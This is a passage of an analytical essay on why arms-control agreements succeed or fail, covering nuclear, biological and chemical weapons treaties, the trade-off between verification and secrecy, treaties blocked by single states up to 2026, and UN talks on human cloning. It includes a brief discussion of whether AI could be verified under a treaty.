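The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections, but only for states without nuclear weapons. States that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their arsenals and promised only to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. The others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA verify that their nuclear activities were peaceful. They could still enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, activities that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had proposed taking out of national hands.

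Inspection was necessary because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An American official argued in 1967 that intelligence could often find a nuclear plant but seldom establish what went on inside it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who quote him in their study *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that states could tolerate inspectors because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

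West Germany is their main example. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets from Western nuclear firms, but they did not mention any wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in inspection, since Moscow would have less reason to attack a country it knew was not building a bomb.

Other scholars put more weight on power. In their accounts, Washington and Moscow worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and coerced some states into joining the treaty, while others won concessions in return. These accounts are compatible with Vaynman and Volpe's explanation, but they make the treaty weaker evidence that rivals can restrain themselves, because the limits the two superpowers agreed on were mostly for other states.

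### Counting launchers from space

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. It objected to the inspectors, and because it had fewer weapons, a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. American officials also worried privately that inspections might disclose details of their warheads and of the devices that helped the warheads get past defences.

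SALT I, the first result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, came eight years later and needed no inspectors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and a five-year interim agreement froze the numbers of missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to reconnaissance satellites, which by then gave each side a good view of the other's forces. The two sides could count silos and submarines from satellite images, but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers. This choice is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's explanation, which accounts for a detail of the agreement as well as its existence. The limit on launchers also left both sides free to add warheads to their existing missiles.

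Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change to the rockets instead. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this had little to do with better satellites, but the United States still had to photograph the silos, and the changes in rockets and satellites probably reinforced each other.

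Political conditions had also changed by the 1970s. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in strategic forces, so a freeze no longer left it behind. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together through the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government seeking an advantage should still want it at the lowest cost, so the pursuit of advantage does not explain why agreements are rare. It might still help explain why Washington wanted the ABM Treaty.

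### A ban without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention went further on paper than the other three agreements, because it banned a whole class of weapon. By signing it in 1972, the United States renounced an offensive programme that President Richard Nixon had already ended on 25 November 1969. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes and provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

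The Soviet programme was much older. In 1928 Jacov Fishman, who ran the Red Army's chemical weapons agency, recommended an offensive biological programme after early animal tests with anthrax. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not rule out such a programme, because it prohibited only the use of biological weapons. Moscow read it as a promise not to use them first, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*.

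At about the time Nixon closed the US biological weapons programme, the Soviet government decided to set up a large new one based on recent advances in biotechnology, including recombinant DNA (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a massive expansion as Moscow was signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. It continued under the Russian Federation into the 1990s.

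Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, ran part of the work. Outsiders could not easily tell its research institutes and production plants from the ordinary pharmaceutical and microbiological industry. The director of one of its four main research institutes defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the whole organisation, followed in 1992. Much of what outsiders know comes from defectors and scientists who later talked about their work. In an earlier article, Zilinskas warned that this testimony covers only the ostensibly civilian part. The Ministry of Defence ran a larger and more important part, which remained unknown in the open literature.

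Inspections might have uncovered some of this, but the United States, like the Soviet Union, resisted them. In 1991 it opposed stronger monitoring of the convention, mainly to protect its own defensive research, according to a history of the Soviet programme cited by Coe and Vaynman. Later attempts to add inspections also failed.

### The trade-off between verification and secrecy

A 1951 CIA estimate advised that the freer the inspection, the harder it would be for the Soviet Union to hide weapons, but also "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Coe and Vaynman build a general theory on this problem. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should prefer a deal that saves money and leaves their relative strength unchanged. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they seldom make one, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But inspectors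 who can find a hidden weapon may also learn how to attack the base, or how weak the country's other forces are.

In their model, a deal therefore has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, and inspections must reveal so little else that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If satellites and spies can deter cheating on their own, nobody needs inspectors and only the first condition matters.

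The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is 30 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p*, which equals 30 − 50*p*. This falls to zero when *p* is 0.6, so detection must reach 60 per cent to deter. Avoiding the arms race saves the state 10. Whether it accepts the deal then depends on what it has to expose to reach 60 per cent:

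| How detection reaches 60 per cent | Saved by avoiding the arms race | Value of secrets exposed | Net result | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors go anywhere | 10 | 15 | −5 | No |
| Inspectors see only selected sites | 10 | 5 | +5 | Yes |
| Satellites are enough | 10 | 0 | +10 | Yes |

The published model is more general. Its condition for a deal without inspectors is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

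Here τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is what the two sides together save through the deal. W is what the cheating state can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses. The cost of arming is k, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is the expected gain. A more decisive weapon raises W, so detection has to be better.

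One surprising result is that the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, if inspection exposed nothing except cheating. The state that might arm could accept perfect inspection without weakening its security, and the other side would be no worse off than without a deal.

Coe and Vaynman also test the theory outside the Cold War. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted the inspections needed to limit those forces, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even once it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it feared that the United States would use the visits to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

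The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either. They nicknamed it "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors even into the factory that made the breakfast cereal.

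The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced narrower inspections. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 came from the same factory and had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate. It measured the second stage through the closed canister, so it could identify an SS-20 without revealing how the SS-25 worked. The governments accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

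Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. In a Politburo debate in August 1986 on inspecting conventional forces, the chief of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think that the military was protecting its reputation more than the country. This fits the theory but also shows a weakness in it. How harmful exposure seemed depended partly on who was judging, and historians usually learn of such judgements from people who already knew how the talks had ended.

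### Telling military from civilian uses

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both dealt with dual-use technologies, but only the Non-Proliferation Treaty had inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain such differences by two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on its appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. A treaty needs closer inspection when military and civilian uses look alike, but close inspection reveals more about a state's armed forces and economy when the technology is widely used.

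They classified 24 weapon technologies in this way, some of them more than once as the technology changed:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on intelligence or restrict where inspectors go |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970, modern biotechnology: hardly any treaties |

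They call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are their best example, because the same governments were also limiting missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, and the United States could not find a way to prove that it was not one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could disclose too much. Rivalry alone cannot explain the lack of progress, because the two governments signed SALT II, a further agreement on missiles, in June 1979, during the first of these talks.

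Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and that access could reveal much about other forces and products. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, although a government could then respond only after the harm was done. Their forecast assumes that inspectors would have to examine the software. A limit on something that outsiders can count, as SALT I counted launchers, might pose less severe problems.

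The comparison with SALT is also popular with campaigners. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) recommends shared code repositories and outside audits of AI systems as counterparts to the verification in SALT. But SALT I succeeded partly because neither side had to open anything to the other, whereas shared code would reveal what governments and companies most want to protect.

### Where the theory fits badly

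The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case for both studies. Modern biotechnology is widespread and its military uses are hard to recognise, so Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts no agreement at all. They count the convention as support anyway, because its lack of verification made it a flawed agreement. But if both a missing treaty and a bad treaty confirm the theory, very little could refute it. Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an arrangement under which nobody arms, so the Soviet Union never made one. The United States still stopped arming, without any assurance that its rival had. A more likely explanation is that Washington had decided it did not need these weapons, a political and military judgement that neither theory covers.

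In the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union might have accepted three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. It is hard to believe that four more visits would have exposed enough to justify losing a complete ban. Bargaining tactics, or doubts about what the American Senate would approve, seem at least as plausible an explanation. Coe and Vaynman attribute domestic disputes to the same trade-off, arguing that sceptics would drop their objections if closer inspection were safe. That argument applies to sceptics who fear cheating, but not to those who simply want to keep testing.

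The Non-Proliferation Treaty differs from a bargain between two rivals because an international agency does the inspecting. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a third party can ease the trade-off if it reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides must trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out. The United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence, which is unlikely to have encouraged that trust.

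Detection also deters cheating only if the cheat faces consequences. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In the invented example, if the penalty for being caught is 5 instead of 20, the chance of detection must reach about 86 per cent to deter cheating. This requires more intrusive inspections, which would probably reveal more about the inspected state.

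A workable inspection scheme does not help when one government does not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about the present, and it also applies to 1964, when the Soviet Union was behind and had good reason to keep building. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to the New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can open the way to arms control. Good relations do not seem to be essential. Egel and Vaynman, writing in War on the Rocks in 2021, found that states had reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and the test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

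## Arms treaties blocked by single states, 1993–2026

The end of the Cold War eased the rivalry behind many of the earlier failures, and the Conference on Disarmament soon completed its most ambitious treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in January 1993. Since then, single states have blocked a ban on nuclear tests, a treaty on the material for nuclear weapons, and an inspection system for biological weapons. Two of the blocking states, India and Pakistan, were not leaders in nuclear technology.

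### Why the chemical weapons ban succeeded

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its parties must declare and destroy their stocks, and declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. The OPCW inspects the stocks and the plants. A party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another party's territory, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote.

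In 1984 the United States proposed chemical weapons inspections that no state could refuse. After the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites, much as they had in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. The final treaty lets inspectors in but allows the host to cover equipment and put away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. No party is known to have requested one of these "challenge inspections" yet.

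Routine inspection was practical for chemical weapons because of how their ingredients are produced. Donald Mahley, an American negotiator, explained this in a speech against a similar system for biological weapons, which the US government published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The ingredients have commercial uses, but companies can make them economically in only a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. States could therefore list the plants and inspect each one regularly, and the mere existence of an unlisted plant would be suspicious. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had expressed hope for the same effect with uranium mines.

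Chemical companies, potentially powerful opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention, helped governments try out inspections, and the industry's main American trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify it. Their reasons were both reputational and commercial. The convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with states that have not joined, so American exporters would have lost sales if their government had stayed out.

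The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states to take effect. It was therefore due to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined, and the US Senate gave its consent five days earlier. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Cheating has continued, most clearly in Syria, which kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

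The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that intrusive inspection can work in a dual-use industry. It is weaker evidence that major powers will give up something they value, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks.

### India and the test ban

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which extends the 1963 ban to underground explosions. Rivalry among the main nuclear powers slowed the talks but did not stop them. China gave up its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions in June 1996. By August the five declared nuclear powers had all stopped testing and supported the treaty, according to The Independent's *India blocks treaty to ban N-tests*. France and China had each completed a last series of tests during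 the talks, so they gave up less by accepting the ban than they would have two years earlier.

India had called for a test ban in the 1950s, but by 1996 it wanted the treaty tied to a timetable for nuclear disarmament. It tabled three papers proposing this in the first week of that year's session, the disarmament research group Acronym Institute reported at the time. Without a timetable, the five recognised nuclear powers could keep their arsenals and improve them without testing, while states that had not finished developing a weapon would lose the chance to test one. The press was then reporting rumours that India was preparing its own test.

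The treaty could take effect only if all 44 named states with nuclear reactors ratified it, including India, Pakistan and Israel, so India's refusal amounted to a veto. Negotiators had settled on this list after a dispute over the options, which *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the talks, labels "numbers, lists and waivers". Britain, China and Russia had pressed for the requirement because they did not want to bind themselves while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Inter Press Service reported that India decided to block the text because of this clause. A government that dislikes a treaty can normally decline to sign it, but India expected the other parties to put pressure on it for as long as it stayed out.

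The treaty then went from deadlock to adoption in less than four weeks:

- On 14 August the chair of the negotiating committee presented his final draft.
- By 20 August he had to report that there was no consensus on the text, or even on sending it to the full Conference. He added that the committee had reached the limits of what it could negotiate, according to a United Nations (1996) press release.
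- On 22 August India's objection ended the talks in Geneva.
- On 23 August Australia said it would take the text to the General Assembly, where, as RFE/RL (1996) pointed out, a majority was enough. The test ban was already item 65 on the Assembly's agenda, so Australia only had to ask the president to resume discussion, as its ambassador explained in a United Nations (1996) briefing.
- On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

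India kept its position, and in late August its foreign minister told parliament that the policy represented "a national consensus" (Lok Sabha, *Statement re*, 1996). Its ambassador promised to tell the world how the entry-into-force clause had come about (United Nations, *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India*, 1996). After the vote, Indian diplomats repeated that they wanted nuclear weapons eliminated in phases within a fixed time (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996). The minister's claim of broad support at home seems fair. India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan followed with its own tests within weeks.

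Some supporters shared this worry about the clause. Malaysia said it would vote for the resolution but complained that the article on entry into force left the treaty "legally inoperative", according to another United Nations (1996) press release. The treaty has still not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, bringing the number of missing ratifications to nine.

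The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its monitoring network is largely built and has detected North Korea's tests. No other state has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. This informal restraint looked less secure in 2026. An American diplomat accused China of secret tests that February, and President Donald Trump had already ordered the United States to resume testing.

### Fissile material and the yearly programme of work

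Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile materials. In December 1993 the General Assembly called, without a vote, for a treaty banning their production for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate in March 1995, but negotiations have never properly begun.

A ban on new production of fissile material would leave existing stocks alone, which suits states that already have plenty. Pakistan and several others wanted the treaty to cover stocks as well. The members were able to agree on the 1995 mandate because it left the question of stocks unresolved and allowed any delegation to raise it later.

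To restart, the talks need a place in the Conference's yearly programme of work. The presidency passes to another member every four working weeks, so a president who wants a programme has about a month to find wording that all 65 members will accept. Four subjects have dominated these attempts:

| Subject | Main supporters of negotiations | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | The United States and its allies | Pakistan |
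| Weapons in outer space | China and Russia | The United States |
| Nuclear disarmament | The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries | The United States, Russia, Britain and France |
| Guarantees against nuclear attack for states without nuclear weapons | The Non-Aligned Movement, including Pakistan | The United States, Britain and France |

Because the members decide on the whole programme at once, they trade one subject against another. Suppose one state will accept talks on fissile material only if there are also talks on outer space, and another will never accept them. No programme that includes fissile material talks can satisfy both states, even if neither objects to talks on that subject. In a body that voted by majority, each subject could pass or fail separately.

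From 1999, China would agree to a fissile material committee only in return for negotiations on weapons in space, which the United States refused. In 2003 China said it could accept discussions on space without a commitment to negotiate, which should have removed the obstacle. But the following year the Bush administration announced that no one could effectively verify a fissile material treaty. Since this new objection came so soon after China gave way, the dispute over linking the two issues had probably hidden other disagreements.

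The Conference has formally broken its deadlock twice since the test ban talks ended. In August 1998, after the Indian and Pakistani tests, it set up a fissile material committee, which met for only a few weeks before the session closed. In May 2009, after the Obama administration dropped the American objection to verification, the members adopted a full programme that included negotiations on fissile material. Pakistan did not oppose the programme at first, but then held up the practical arrangements until the year ended. It has openly refused negotiations since 2010. In 2018, 2022 and some later years, the Conference created subsidiary bodies to discuss the main subjects, but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

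Pakistan argues that India has more fissile material, and that a ban on new production would make the gap permanent. The gap could also widen, because in 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, exempted India from their usual restrictions. India can therefore buy foreign uranium for its power reactors and keep its own for weapons. The Soviet Union made a similar argument against the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964. Pakistan's objection is fairly clear evidence for the rivalry explanation, although the rivalry is between two regional powers, not between Washington and Moscow or Beijing.

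Supporters have tried to make progress outside the Conference. In 2012 the General Assembly voted, with only Pakistan against, to set up a group of 25 government experts to consider what a treaty might contain. A similar group met in 2017 and 2018. Pakistan refused to take part in either. Both groups were set up to make recommendations, and no negotiation followed.

### The biological weapons protocol

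The third blocked agreement was meant to give the Biological Weapons Convention the inspections it had lacked since 1972. In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations, arguing that no international system could verify compliance, and accepted only a technical study. The Clinton administration agreed that full verification was unachievable but hoped that more openness would deter some violations. In September 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol by consensus.

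Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that that mandate already contained most of the later disputes. In his account, each bloc had its own subject included as a condition of its consent. Western states wanted declarations, visits and investigations. Russia wanted definitions of the convention's terms, and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted measures on trade and scientific cooperation.

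Russia proposed that a laboratory would count as compliant if it held less than a set quantity of each microbe. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, compliance depends instead on what the microbes are for, since a few kilograms can be enough for an attack and a production plant can grow that much from a small culture in days. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not understand the wording. Russia also wanted the Security Council, where it has a veto, to decide whether to investigate suspected violations, and later wanted to bar evidence from defectors.

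Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign against export controls. They wanted to abolish the Australia Group, through which mostly Western states coordinate limits on sales of materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. Under their proposal, exporters would have had to accept a buyer's written assurance, and an expert panel could have overruled a refusal by majority vote. An exporter that suspected a weapons programme would have had to show the panel its intelligence. Ward thinks that Iran, and perhaps China, hoped to supply weapons programmes of their own. Many other developing countries simply wanted access to technology and help with laboratories and vaccines.

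The group's chairman, Tibor Toth of Hungary, issued a compromise text on 30 March 2001. Chairmen had ended the chemical weapons and test ban talks in the same way. On 25 July, two days into what was meant to be the final session, the United States rejected it. Mahley gave several reasons:

- The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Any list would be incomplete and soon out of date, and inspectors could visit only a small sample of it.
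- Even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.
- Visits could expose trade secrets. The capacity of a plant, for example, reveals the size of its market. Companies that used the protocol's safeguards to hide such details might look guilty.
- The United States had the largest declared programme of defence against biological weapons, so it had the most military information to lose.
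- Some provisions would have prevented the Senate from consenting to ratification.

These reasons go further than Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because Mahley claimed that closer inspection of biology would expose secrets and still find nothing. The worry about secrets was real. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had been running undisclosed projects, including building a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small production plant. Officials called the work defensive, but inspectors might well have questioned it.

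Within months, the British critics Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) replied in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, calling the American arguments illogical and saying several had no basis in the text. They thought Washington was judging the protocol by the wrong standard. In their view, it only had to add to other measures, such as export controls, protective equipment and the threat of sanctions, so that a government would expect a weapons programme to fail or be discovered. They also doubted that the American objections were as old as Mahley claimed. The United States had submitted about 16 of the group's more than 450 working papers, against 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa, and few of the American papers suggested a basic dislike of the approach. As late as 2000, the United States had signed NATO and G8 statements supporting the protocol.

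The number of working papers is weak evidence, because the American government was divided for most of the talks and may have had little agreed policy to submit. The change of administration clearly mattered, however. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Secretary of State Colin Powell thought the Clinton team would probably have reached the same conclusion. But Elisa Harris, who had coordinated the Clinton team's policy on biological weapons, said the team would have "embraced" the protocol.

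Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and others asked to go back to the old draft, with all its disputed passages. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. But Pearson and his colleagues record that over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported finishing the protocol on the basis of the chairman's text that July. The two accounts are compatible, since a state can accept a text as a basis and still demand large changes to it. Ward had also left the delegation before the text appeared. Because Washington rejected the protocol first, the other governments never had to show how far they would compromise.

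Many delegates had expected the United States to reject the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Rissanen (2001), reporting from Geneva in *BWC Protocol Bulletin*, wrote that they were surprised when it rejected any protocol at all. Japan called American participation "imperative", and most states were unwilling to go on without it. The group could not agree on a final report because its members disagreed about whether to blame the United States.

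The parties settled for yearly meetings of experts from 2003. In December 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention, and its remit again includes compliance and verification. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes some progress on a body to follow scientific developments at the group's August 2026 session. But states were still arguing over transfer controls, as they had been since 1994, and the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for the 2027 review conference.

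### The nuclear treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It restricted each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China.

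China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and it refused to take part. Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary, told the Conference on Disarmament that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". Russia replied that Britain and France should then be included too, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. China has good reason to refuse while it is far behind the United States and Russia, since equal limits would not bind it for years and limits at current levels would keep it behind.

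Voting rules cannot explain the end of New START, because the treaty had only two parties and no UN body was involved. Lack of attention is not a convincing explanation either, since officials from both countries discussed the treaty in Abu Dhabi as it expired and, by the Kremlin's account, agreed that talks should start soon. Six months later no dialogue was under way, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the anniversary. At the end of September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 October Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in China the following month, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm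 soát vũ khí* (2026), a Vietnamese report.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, for the third time in a row. The parties last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

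The main dispute at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the delegates. "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus", he said, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

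The delegates had already removed much of the document's substance to try to reach consensus. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they had cut expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", and a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START. The failure therefore mattered less than it might seem, since the document would have created no new duties and hardly addressed the most urgent problems.

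Analysts disagree about how much the Iranian dispute was to blame. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes all three failures to single regional issues and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament, and says that several states were ready to obstruct in 2026, whereas Russia had acted alone in 2022. Goodman's remedy might produce a document, but if Chatham House is right about the five powers, it would probably not bring disarmament closer.

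### What a majority vote can change

In 1996, India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where adoption required consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly in New York, which adopted it 19 days after India's block. Rivalry among the major powers cannot explain the deadlock in Geneva, because the subject was already on the agenda and all five declared nuclear powers supported the finished text. But the General Assembly vote did not oblige India to join, and it left in place the list of 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

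Supporters of a fissile material treaty could have negotiated one through the Assembly, where they have had the votes since at least 2012. But a treaty without Pakistan would not stop production there, and India would be unlikely to stop if Pakistan continued. Several nuclear powers also prefer to keep the talks in the Conference, where they have a veto. The consensus rule thus protects other states besides the one using it, which may be why military powers were content to leave the talks on autonomous weapons under the same rule. Those talks were extended for two more years in late 2026 (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

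Most states negotiating the biological weapons protocol had a nearly complete text but chose not to proceed without the United States. They could have looked for a way to adopt it outside the UN's consensus bodies, as supporters of other treaties have done. But inspectors would then have gone mainly to countries that few people suspected, and the United States, which had the largest declared defence programme, would have been exempt.

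The rule on entry into force may matter as much as the rule on adoption. If the test ban had required any 65 ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, it would have taken effect more than twenty years ago for the states that ratified it. India might also not have blocked the text in Geneva, since the treaty could have taken effect for other states without it. But Britain, China and Russia had insisted on making India's ratification a requirement because they did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test, so they might not have joined a treaty with the easier rule.

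## Human cloning and solar geoengineering at the UN since 2001

Most of the failed nuclear and biological agreements collapsed at least partly because a state feared losing a military advantage. Human cloning and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it) offered no government a comparable weapon when they came before the UN. States still could not agree on a treaty about cloning, or even on a study of geoengineering.

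### A ban with almost no opponents

By 2001 some researchers had announced that they would soon try to clone a human being. France and Germany asked the General Assembly to prepare a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating an embryo with the genes of an existing person and bringing it to birth. Research cloning, or therapeutic cloning, starts the same way, but scientists then take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. They hope to use the cells to study and treat disease.

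The two governments left research cloning out because they did not think a broader ban could win the consensus a UN treaty needed, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Germany's delegate told the Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, that only a narrow treaty gave states a chance "to win the race against some irresponsible researchers", in the words of a United Nations press release.

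On 12 December 2001 the Assembly adopted the resolution *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2001) without a vote. It created a committee open to all member states, whose first task was only to work out a mandate for negotiations. When the committee first met, the United Nations reported that France hoped to finish this step in 2002 and that both sponsors wanted a treaty before the end of 2003. Working out a mandate first gave other governments time to dispute the treaty's scope before anyone had drafted it.

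In October 2002 the committee's chairman reported that every speaker in its talks had opposed reproductive cloning. But the United States, Spain, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too. They thought it just as wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it, and feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly authorise this. The American delegate also doubted that anyone could enforce a narrow ban. He argued that once laboratories had cloned embryos, it would be virtually impossible to control what they did with them. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had used similar reasoning about nationally owned uranium mines.

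Supporters of the narrow treaty replied that demanding a wider ban would delay the one measure everybody wanted. Germany's delegate warned that two doctors expected the first cloned baby within a year or two. Norway opposed both kinds of cloning but wanted to ban reproductive cloning first, because it feared that tackling both together would cause delay. Liechtenstein argued that even supporters of a total ban would gain from a narrow treaty, because it would discourage unethical conduct in every state without encouraging it in any.

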